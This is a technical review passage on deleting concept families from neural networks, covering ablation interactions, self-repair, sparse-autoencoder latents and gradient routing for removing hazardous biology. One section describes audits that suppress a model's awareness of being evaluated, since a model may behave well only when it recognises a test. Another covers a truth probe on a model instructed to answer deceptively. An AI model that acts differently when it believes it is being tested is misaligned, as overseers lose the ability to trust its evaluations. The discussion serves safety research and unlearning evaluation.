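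The family should be the part that changes within each pair, not the content that the pair shares. Suppose the family is the content, and the full representation is (c, s + c). The first coordinate identifies the content perfectly, but deleting it leaves s + c, which still contains information about c. The theorem describes only the identified block, so it doesn't rule this out. If the pairs instead differ only in hue, the code keeps everything except hue, and it reveals hue only as far as retained concepts such as lightness do. In the ideal case, this certifies both absence and selectivity for any predictor.

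### Whether language models meet the assumptions

These conditions hold at best roughly for language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, and one sentence can have several meanings, so text isn't a smooth, invertible function of underlying factors. Translations and paraphrases provide pairs of texts with the same meaning but different wording, but these pairs would identify meaning as a whole, not biology specifically. No suitable pairs exist for biology. The theorem also assumes an encoder trained with that particular loss, whereas language models learn to predict the next token. An editor could train such an encoder on a model's activations, but the certificate would then cover the encoder's output, not the original network.

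Dalili and Mahdavi prove a guarantee for their own autoencoder that needs no pairs. If the data consist of a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, a group has enough latents, only one group can be active, and λ is small enough, then at the lowest possible loss one group covers exactly the feature's subspace, though the coordinates inside the group remain undetermined here too. These assumptions don't hold for weekdays, which form seven clusters around a ring, or for real activations, which contain many features at once.

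Dalili and Mahdavi cite a condition from signal processing that is sufficient for separating several active features. If s blocks are active, the cosine between any direction in one block and any direction in another must be below 1/(2s − 1). They also report overlaps for a GPT-2 autoencoder with ten active groups, for which the limit would be 0.053. Among its 500 most active groups, the median across pairs of the largest cosine between two groups was 0.131, more than twice the limit. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee recovery, but recovery may still succeed because the condition isn't necessary and the learned groups may differ from the true features.

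Training can also leave out rare members of a family. Let m be the average squared length of the inputs along some direction. If a group keeps a share w of the component along that direction, the direction adds m(1 − w)² + λw to the loss. The best choice is w = 1 − λ/(2m), or zero if m is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a member whose own direction has a squared length of 10 gets a place in the block if it occurs in one input in 20, where m is 0.5. If it occurs in one input in 100, m is only 0.1, and training leaves it out. This would happen to a rare pathogen with a direction of its own, but not to a rare day on the weekday circle, because that day shares its plane with the others.

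## What the rest of the network does when a block is removed

An editor usually judges a chosen block by how the output changes when she deletes it. But deletion also changes the inputs to every later layer, so those layers compute something different. The effect of deleting a block can therefore be much larger or smaller than the sum of the effects of deleting its parts.

### Two routes to one answer

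Suppose a network recognises red objects by two routes, each of which gives 1 when the object is red. Either route is enough if the output is the larger of the two values, but both are necessary if the output is their product. The table shows how far the output falls after each deletion.

| Output | Delete first route | Delete second route | Sum | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
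| Product | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An editor who tested the first network's routes one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the second network, once one route is deleted, deleting the other has no further effect, so adding the two separate effects counts the same loss twice. The *interaction* between the routes is the effect of deleting both minus the sum of the separate effects, which is 1 in the first network and −1 in the second.

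Testing every pair of parts isn't enough either. If a network has three routes to an answer and any one of them suffices, deleting one or two changes nothing, and deleting all three removes the answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues write the effect of deleting a set of parts as a sum with one term for each part, each pair, each group of three, and so on (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026). In this example, only the term for all three routes is nonzero.

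A known mechanism in the language model GPT-2 small illustrates the problem. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (components that move information between words) help produce that name. In the intact model, the correct name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Deleting the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Deleting all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from deleting each one separately.

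### An additive model and where it fails

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, starts from a network whose parts do add up. Each part writes a fixed vector vᵢ, multiplied by a coefficient αᵢ that depends on the input x:

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ(x)vᵢ.

F₀ is everything else the network computes. A linear readout turns F(x) into a score, whose sign is the network's decision. Deleting a part subtracts its term and doesn't change the others, so the effects of deletions on the score add exactly.

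Even when the effects of deleting several parts of a network add up in the score, their effects on the decision may not. Suppose the sign of the score determines the decision, three parts contribute −0.5 each, and everything else contributes 0.5, for a score of −1. Deleting one part raises the score to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged, but deleting all three raises it to 0.5 and reverses the decision. A sudden fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the parts interact inside the network, and anyone editing the network should measure the scores as well.

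The same example shows why patching, which copies in a part's value from another input, can give a different result from deletion. If each part contributes 1 on the other input, patching any one of them raises the score by 1.5 and reverses the decision. Each part then looks decisive when patched, even though deleting it leaves the decision unchanged. In one small network that Khemais trained, patching the output of a single MLP (the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer) changed 85 per cent of answers, but ablating the weights that feed that output still left 57 per cent of answers correct.

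In a transformer, the additive model fails because the MLP reads what the attention heads in its layer have written. Let r be the representation after attention, η the contribution that the editor deletes from a head, and g the combination of normalisation and MLP. If she also deletes part of the MLP's output, let Q be the projection onto that part; otherwise Q is zero. The additive model omits the term

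Δ = (I − Q)[g(r − η) − g(r)].

This is zero if she edits only the MLP, because η is then zero. It is generally nonzero if she edits a head, even if she leaves the MLP alone. When η is small, it is close to −(I − Q)Dg(r)η, where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. If the curvature of g is bounded, the approximation error is at most proportional to the squared length of η.

Khemais trained small transformers to look up values by their keys. A marker shows whether the key in a query is plain or in a fixed code, which the network has to undo before the lookup. Removing one attention head from one of these networks made it decode nearly every key, including the plain ones:

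| Removed from the network | Plain keys wrongly decoded | Coded keys wrongly taken literally | Correct answers on the other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 93% | – | 96.3% (coded) |
| The same head and its layer's MLP | – | 97.7% | 99.7% (plain) |

Deleting the larger block thus caused the opposite failure, rather than a worse version of the same one. An editor who had tested only the head would have predicted the wrong kind of damage from deleting both.

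This reversal can't happen in the additive model if each deletion removes the whole difference between a plain query and its coded counterpart and leaves the average of their scores unchanged. Both queries would then receive that average score, whichever parts the editor deleted. Khemais discusses the interaction term as a possible cause, but a simpler one fits the measurements better. The average was 4.2 from zero and the larger deletion shifted it by 6.3, which is enough to change its sign without any interaction.

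Across all 39 possible deletions in five networks, the additive model predicted the edited network's answers less well when the measured interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 deletions failed on the full set, so the size of the interaction is useful as a warning but doesn't give a reliable threshold for accepting a prediction. Khemais also derives a condition that guarantees both queries in a pair end up on the same side of the decision. The condition held for only 10 per cent of the pairs tested, while 44.5 per cent ended up on the same side, so it misses most of the cases it is meant to cover.

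Interactions also cross layers. A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), splits the total interaction for deletions that span several layers into a within-layer part and a remainder. The median size was 0.31 for the within-layer part, 0.59 for the remainder and 0.30 for the total, because the two parts often partly cancelled. The total can therefore be small even when the changes inside the network are large.

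### Deleting a concept at several depths

Later layers may rebuild a deleted concept, so an editor may want to delete it at several layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied how the directions of 17 concepts change with depth in 29 language models. He divided each model into stretches of layers around the points where a concept was most distinct, averaging 2.21 stretches per concept. The average cosine between a concept's direction at the start and end of a stretch was 0.285, so a direction from one layer may fit another badly.

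In three models, Henry tested every combination of deletion sites for 42 concepts with more than one site. At the final layer, he measured each concept's *separation*, the distance between the averages of texts with and without the concept, divided by the spread within each group.

| Model | Concepts tested | Reduction from all sites, compared with the best single site | Concepts for which all sites did better |
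|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 15 | 10 points smaller | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 9 points smaller | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 6 points larger | 13 |

Deleting more directions made the removal less complete in two of the three models. One explanation is that the later directions were out of date, because Henry estimated all of them in the unedited model. Suppose the stored direction is (1, 0) and an earlier deletion has moved the concept to (0.8, 0.6). Projecting out the stored direction leaves (0, 0.6), or 36 per cent of the concept's squared length. Henry warns that he can't distinguish this from a genuine interaction between the sites using his data. Re-estimating each direction after the previous edit, as concept scrubbing does, would help separate the two explanations.

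The deepest site was the most effective single site for 40 of the 42 concepts. That site is at or next to the layer where Henry measured the result, so the model can do little to rebuild a concept before the measurement. The site's effectiveness therefore doesn't show that the concepts are mainly located there.

In a separate test on all 29 models, deleting the concept's direction reduced separation by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for random directions. That average excludes cases where deletion did not reduce separation. In GPT-2 small, deletion increased separation for 12 of the 17 concepts.

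### How later layers compensate

Researchers call the compensation seen in GPT-2 *self-repair*. It requires no retraining, so it can affect a deletion from the first input onwards. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures it through each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to an answer's score, apart from its influence on other layers. The paper deletes one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and adds up the resulting changes in the direct effects of all later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that deleting single attention heads also triggers compensation across ordinary training text. It describes this compensation as imperfect and noisy, and traces part of it to a small set of neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

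Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that deleting part of a network doesn't switch anything on in the rest of it. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score for the correct answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. Deleting the first neuron removes its contribution and the subtraction it caused, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The later neuron seems to have repaired part of the damage, but it follows the same rule before and after the deletion.

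They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons with a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no difference between true and false, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution E of later neurons and other directions, and fitted the line

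E = own contribution + γλ.

A negative γ means the later component opposes the core. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. A component that stayed inactive until the core failed should instead have shown a flat response followed by a rise. Renormalisation, which can also enlarge surviving signals after a deletion, explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the components tested for it.

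Setting a neuron to zero can do more than remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, removes the difference. Setting it to 0 moves it four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement normally does, so later layers receive an exaggerated signal for "false". The replacement value therefore affects both the damage and the apparent repair.

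Gong and colleagues instead describe the GPT-2 backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues examined ten heads in the same mechanism and found that seven followed the linear rule, all of them opposing the heads that write the name. This favours Ahmad and colleagues' account for those seven, but the rule covers only doses between −1 and 1, and their larger study concerns a single task. The disagreement matters because an editor could look for standing opposition before deleting anything. In the four larger models, components whose weights more closely matched the core's output tended to respond more strongly (correlations of 0.55 to 0.82).

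To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of deleting each remaining head, both in the intact model and after deleting the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best score from the intact model alone. As a control, they selected 16 sets from 5,000 random sets of three heads to match the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Deleting these sets instead gave 40 per cent, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage.

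The method can still miss backup heads that can replace each other. If either of two heads can do what the deleted main heads did, deleting only one of the two has no effect. An editor can delete the backups she finds and search again, but she would still miss such a pair in any round that tests one head at a time.

If the rest of the network successfully compensates for the deleted block, the family has not been fully removed. When the network still answers questions about the family, and the retained concepts can't account for the answers, some of the remaining representation must contain information about the family.

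### Comparison sets for a group of features

Anyone who deletes a group of sparse-autoencoder latents needs a comparison group of the same size, but matching the size isn't enough because most latents are inactive on any given input. If 100 of 16,384 latents are active, a random set of 54 contains 0.33 active ones on average, so subtracting their contributions will usually change nothing.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They studied how the language model Gemma 2 2B follows patterns given in its prompt, and selected groups of latents active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples. They deleted each group at the last word of the prompt, then repeated the test with 20 random groups of the same size whose latents were active about as often and as strongly. The table gives accuracy after deleting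 the selected group, then the average for the random groups, with the number of latents in brackets. Accuracy before deletion was 100 per cent because the test used only examples the model had answered correctly.

| Task | ReLU autoencoder | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word after a repeated sequence | 95.7 / 98.3 (5) | 65.1 / 95.7 (5) | 64.3 / 95.8 (4) |
| Give the label for a set of words | 76.5 / 93.4 (25) | 18.4 / 93.6 (9) | 19.9 / 94.7 (14) |
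| Complete a rule about invented categories | 71.3 / 94.4 (78) | 47.1 / 95.7 (22) | 17.9 / 92.1 (20) |
| Translate a word | 89.9 / 98.7 (27) | 72.9 / 98.2 (14) | 66.0 / 97.5 (16) |

Removing the selected group lowered accuracy more than removing the controls in all twelve comparisons. With nine TopK latents, accuracy on the labelling task fell to 18.4 per cent, against 93.6 per cent for the controls, so the loss of activity alone can't explain the result. The difference was only 2.6 points for copying with the ReLU autoencoder.

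Hoang and colleagues caution that the results don't show every selected latent is necessary. One or two of the nine could cause most of the damage, or several could be interchangeable. The control also doesn't show that the damage is limited to the targeted ability. Some latents belong to the groups for several tasks, so deleting a group to remove one ability could harm another.

The latents a probe relies on may have little influence on the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked latents by alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 latents appeared in the top 200 of both lists.

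Deleting 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent of the model's answers, and deleting 54 changed 27 per cent. Deleting latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and deleting random ones changed 1 per cent. Yet deleting the probe-only latents shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones. An auditor who reused the old probe could therefore mistake a change in its reading for the removal of whatever drives the behaviour.

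The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half the data and tested them on the other half. The shared group then changed 12.2 per cent of answers and the probe-only group 8.5 per cent. The random group is also a lenient control, because they matched it for size but not activity.

The model still answered "True" or "False" after every deletion. This check rules out broken output, but a model that always answered "False" would also pass it. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy didn't improve. The deletion had pushed the model towards one answer without making it more honest. The effect peaked at about 96 deleted latents and then declined because deleting more partly cancelled the push, so deleting a larger group can change behaviour less than deleting a smaller one.

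### Suppressing features during an audit

Developers also suppress groups of features to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated, both in honeypot scenarios (situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving) and in longer audits. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that latents related to evaluation, including one labelled "AI safety", had become more active late in training. The researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting a chosen amount of these latents' directions. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar approach for Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, in which Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness of a test and studies whether suppressing it changes behaviour.

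Unlike deletion, steering can reverse a signal instead of removing it if it subtracts too much, so an auditor needs to try several strengths. She should compare each with equally strong steering along unrelated but similarly active latents. She also needs to check the model's performance on ordinary tasks, since a disrupted model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to the test.

Comparison with random latents can't rule out every alternative explanation. If a latent labelled "AI safety" represents both safety tests and the motive to act safely, suppressing it could cause misbehaviour even in a model that had never recognised a test. Latents about safety in contexts unrelated to evaluation would make a better comparison.

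### How many combinations to test

A block with k parts has 2^k subsets, so testing every combination of deletions takes 2^k runs, including one with nothing deleted. Khemais and Henry could test every combination because they studied only a few parts at a time. For the forty colour dimensions in the opening example, the same test would take about 1.1 trillion runs, or 35 years at a thousand runs per second.

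| Test | Deletions for 40 parts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each part alone | 40 | parts that can replace each other |
| Every pair | 780 | larger groups whose members can replace each other |
| The whole block | 1 | which parts matter |
| The whole block, then the block with each part restored in turn | 41 | parts that work only in combination |
| Every subset | about 1.1 trillion | backups outside the block |

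To learn what deleting the block does, an editor needs only to delete the whole block at once and compare the result with matched controls. The other tests help explain the result or find a smaller block that works as well.

Searching for backups outside the block is harder. Deleting three heads from GPT-2 small leaves 141, which have about 2.8 × 10^42 possible combinations. Gong and colleagues propose a method that takes about 280 runs instead, but it can't prove that no backup exists. Such a proof would have to show that the remaining representation contains no information about the family at some layer through which all later computation passes. No combination of later components could then restore that information.

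## Training a network to keep a family in a removable block

Ordinary training lets every example change every weight, so an editor has to search the finished network for a family and its backups. The alternative is to choose a block of weights before training and let the family's examples change only that block. If this works, the editor already knows where the family is and can delete it. Fraser and Wielopolski pursued the same aim with penalties that drew colours towards chosen dimensions. Gradient routing and its successors instead control which weights each example can change.

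### Gradient routing

During training, backpropagation calculates how the prediction error would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change, called gradients, tell the optimiser how to adjust the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying some gradients by zero, depending on the training example. If a is a unit's activation and m is 1 or 0, the network uses

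m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The unit outputs a in either case, so the prediction stays the same. But when m is 0, the example can't adjust the weights that produced a.

Cloud and colleagues first tested this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. During training, images of 0 to 4 could shape only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the other 16. A new decoder, trained on the second half alone, reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every 0 to 4. This result is notable because an autoencoder trained on one group of digits can normally reconstruct the other group too. They call the new decoder a "certificate", but it is a kind of probe, so its failure shows only that the second half passed a test.

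The labels don't have to cover the whole family. In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension. After training, the output vectors for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among those most closely aligned with that dimension. The researchers call this effect *absorption* (unrelated to absorption in sparse autoencoders). They explain that once a block supplies useful features for a topic, those features also improve predictions on unlabelled examples of the topic, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

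In their largest experiment, they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those units raised the loss (the error in predicting the next token) by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the retained concepts more than the family. Brief training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. After that, and after retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

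### Which weights each text can change

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called *selective gradient masking* in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Blocking the gradient at a unit protects the weights that produce its activation, but not the outgoing weights that pass the activation on, so biology texts could still change outgoing weights outside the block. The new method computes every gradient normally and then zeroes the gradients of individual weights, which protects the outgoing weights as well.

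The editor reserves a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer as the block. She then sorts the training texts into three groups:

| Label | While the network makes its prediction | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Family | block on | only those in the block |
| Retained | block off | only those outside the block |
| None | block on | all |

Training switches the block off for retained texts so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Otherwise, the block could learn general features, and deleting it would harm the network's other abilities, as in the virology experiment. The unlabelled group is for texts that a classifier can't confidently label, so it may contain members of the family.

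After training, the editor sets all the weights and biases in the block to zero. Disconnection then holds exactly, as it does in any other weight ablation. Whether the family is absent from the other weights depends on how well the training worked, which has to be measured.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove a language, because this let them control exactly which labels were missing. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and machine translations of the same stories into Spanish, 1.2 billion tokens in all. The block consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units in each layer.

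When 1 per cent of the Spanish text had no label, the edited model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never seen any. Its English was slightly worse than that of a model trained after the labelled Spanish was filtered out, and about as good as that model's had been four fifths of the way through training. At equal English loss, however, selective gradient masking removed more Spanish than filtering did. The difference was greatest when the classifier found between 40 and 80 per cent of the Spanish text. When the classifier found all of it, filtering removed Spanish just as well and did less harm to English.

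Shilov and colleagues adjusted these losses to make the comparison fairer. Deleting the block can make Spanish words extremely improbable, which would make the removal look more thorough than it is. They therefore trained one extra number per vocabulary item to correct the output probabilities, and did the same for the filtered models.

The experiment doesn't establish absence in the strict sense. Many Spanish tokens never occur in English, so the researchers let both languages update the token embeddings, which are outside the block. The edited model therefore still contains vectors trained partly on Spanish text.

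They also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly unlabelled texts changed each part of the network, relative to that part's size. Spanish texts changed the block much more than English texts did. But outside the block, the two languages caused similar-sized changes, which seems hard to reconcile with how little knowledge of Spanish remained in the edited model. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

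### Measuring leakage

Some of what the network learns from unlabelled Spanish ends up outside the block. To measure how much, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss of each. For an edited model, they then found how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. *Leakage* is

Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs / unlabelled Spanish tokens the edited model saw.

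In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. With the block deleted, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from every Spanish text that the filter misses.

A small percentage can still be a lot of text. With 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage in this model was at most about 2 per cent, but 2 per cent of 287 million tokens is 5.7 million, while a dangerous laboratory protocol might take up only a few thousand.

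Leakage equates two models that have the same average loss on Spanish test stories. It doesn't bound what a model retains, because models with the same average can retain different knowledge. Suppose a family has two equally common topics. A model with a loss of 4 on both has the same average as one with a loss of 2 on the first and 6 on the second, although the second model retains much more knowledge of the first topic. If the first topic is the dangerous one, the average loss doesn't reveal this difference.

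General damage can also make leakage look smaller. If deleting the block harms predictions of every kind, the Spanish loss rises and the equivalent number of Spanish tokens falls, even if the network has lost no knowledge of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues calculated their leakage figures without the correction to the output probabilities, so the figures may be too low for this reason. The measure also ignores information that a probe could find in the representation but the model doesn't use in its predictions. A bound would have to limit all of these possibilities under stated assumptions.

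### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used a more realistic family. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. The block was again tiny, consisting of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer.

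They compared the edited model with two others trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these often contain some biology.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into a *compute penalty*, the fraction of its compute budget that ordinary training could have left unused and still reached the same loss. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

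| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties for general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with text on other subjects replacing the biology that was removed. The 5 per cent penalty for selective gradient masking (given as 6 per cent elsewhere in the paper) measures the method's harm to ordinary uses.

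The middle row shows substantial collateral damage. Some of it is unavoidable, since biology helps a model predict medical text, and even the weak filter caused a small loss. Selective gradient masking did five times as much damage as the weak filter on this measure, but it also removed more biology, so Shilov and colleagues compared the models at equal loss on the related subjects. The model trained with selective gradient masking predicted biology worst. That supports their claim of a better trade-off, but it does not show that the removal is harmless.

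The difference between 95 and 99 per cent is uncertain because the conversion relies on curves fitted to only four models, the smallest of which used about 1.8 per cent as much compute as the largest. A penalty of 99 per cent corresponds to 1 per cent of the compute, which is outside the fitted range. A separate analysis of individual tokens shows that loss rose broadly across biology vocabulary, so a few extreme failures don't explain the result.

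The model was already poor at biology before the researchers deleted the block, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from preventing the network from learning biology, rather than from storing it in the block and deleting it. In another version, the researchers enlarged the block and let biology texts update the embeddings and the MLPs' outgoing weights throughout the network. The penalty was then 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after it. Sharing more weights made the full model better at biology but left more biology in the network after deletion.

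### Relearning, compared with a model that never saw the data

Any network that can still learn can relearn biology from biology texts, so the permanence of a removal has to be judged against a reference, naturally a model that never saw those texts. If the edited model relearns much faster than the reference model, something left in its weights must be helping. If it takes just as long, an attacker gains little by starting from it. Certified removal of training data uses the same comparison, but its ε limits every statistical difference between the two models, while relearning speed is a single measurement.

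A model trained without a topic also provides a baseline for how poorly a model should perform on that topic after a successful removal. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models on children's stories while leaving out some of the topics. On the missing topics, these models did as well as ordinary models trained with 78 per cent of the compute, because much of what they needed was general knowledge of English. An edited model that does equally well on a removed topic may therefore have retained nothing specific to it.

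To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues retrained all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until the biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything:

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

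After ordinary training, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes the model to scramble its internal representations of the unwanted texts. The model quickly recovered the biology, which indicates that most of it was still in the weights. By contrast, a model trained with selective gradient masking was about as resistant to recovery as one that had never seen the articles.

A model might also relearn slowly because it is damaged, and the edited model started with worse general knowledge than the filtered models. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as the edited model. The edited model still needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first. They infer that some of the biology had been erased only superficially. An attacker who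 needs one topic rather than all of biology might benefit from that early drop, which the total number of steps doesn't measure.

The 350-step figure is for one way of retraining, and a better attack could be faster. The attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained, and could get it free from Wikipedia. Someone with a saved copy of the block wouldn't need to retrain at all.

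Filtering is a good reference only if the filter finds the relevant texts. Roland and colleagues examined what happens when it doesn't, using a related method that adds a small removable module to each layer for every family. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half of the training data had no labels, the filtered models did as well on the domains to be removed as ordinary training does with 85 per cent of its compute. Models trained with the new method did as well as ordinary training with 60 per cent of its compute once their modules were deleted. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

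### Moving a family into removable experts

These methods require training from scratch, which is no help with a model that already exists. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move a family after training. They use *mixture-of-experts* models, which have many small networks, called experts, in each layer. A router chooses a few of them for each token, for example 8 out of 256. Their method, REX, has five steps:

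1. In each layer, it finds the eight experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It adds copies of them to the layer and weakens the originals.
2. It continues training, letting hazardous text change only the new experts and ordinary text only the original ones. The router learns from both. For ordinary text, the new experts are switched off.
3. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text elsewhere.
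4. It deletes the new experts.
5. It applies RMU to some of the remaining experts to suppress the hazardous knowledge they still contain.

The next table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology where guessing scores 25 per cent. Fine-tuning here means ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens, with the life-science material removed.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
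|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

Deleting the new experts left between 65 and 84 per cent of the original accuracy above chance, so the family remained largely intact in the rest of the network. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of it stays in the original experts and some in parts that the second step never changes, such as the attention layers and the embeddings. In Qwen3.5, the new experts didn't change during that step either, so any biology they contained was a copy.

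The new experts did matter, however. Deleting them from Intern-S2 lowered accuracy from 79.4 per cent to 64.3 per cent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9 per cent.

The paper's main result is that deleting the new experts lowers Qwen3.5's accuracy by 48.4 points, from 80.8 to 32.4, after RMU has already suppressed the knowledge elsewhere in the model. Before RMU, the same deletion lowered accuracy by 18.9 points. RMU alone lowered it by only 1.0, but RMU and the deletion together lowered it by 49.4. A network with two routes to the same answer, either of which is enough, would produce this pattern, so the 48.4-point drop doesn't show that the knowledge was stored only in the new experts.

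Fine-tuning also shows that only the loss from removing the experts lasted. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, it restored accuracy almost exactly to the level before RMU. The fine-tuning data contained little or no biology, so most of the recovered knowledge must have still been in the remaining weights after RMU.

Accuracy recovered less when the developer fine-tuned the model with the new experts in place and deleted them afterwards. Jin and colleagues explain that biology-related updates then go mainly into the new experts and are deleted with them. This helps a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. But someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so their fine-tuning is closer to the case where accuracy recovered more.

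The unintended loss of accuracy was again greatest in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the questions on a broad test of general knowledge but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the lost accuracy.

### Objections and replies

Shilov and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept because their models are orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones. They add that biology probably made up a larger share of their training text than real hazardous material would. Leakage fell steadily as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but that range is narrow and the training set grew along with the model.

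Roland and colleagues extended the evidence to models with 5 billion parameters. At every size, deleting the modules gave results close to data filtering, and performance on the removed domains fell further behind that of ordinarily trained models as the models grew. They trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. Larger models' growing resistance to relearning is partly to be expected, because the relearning test always used about half a million tokens per domain, a shrinking fraction of the training data as models grow. They don't know whether the trend continues in the largest models, or whether later instruction training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

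Loss is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Shilov and colleagues reply that their models are too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge, and that the analysis of individual tokens and the relearning test both suggest that the knowledge was really removed. Larger models can be tested directly, but REX shows that a model can score near chance on hazardous biology and still recover much of its accuracy after training on other subjects.

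Users can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Even a model with no stored knowledge of virology may be able to follow a virology paper pasted into the conversation. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that filtered models have this weakness. They expect their own method to share it and recommend removal as one of several layers of defence.

The hardest objection to answer is that a family can overlap with useful knowledge. For example, much of what someone needs to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm another, and claim only that gradient routing could make the trade-off less severe. Roland and colleagues agree that clean separation may be impossible with any method.

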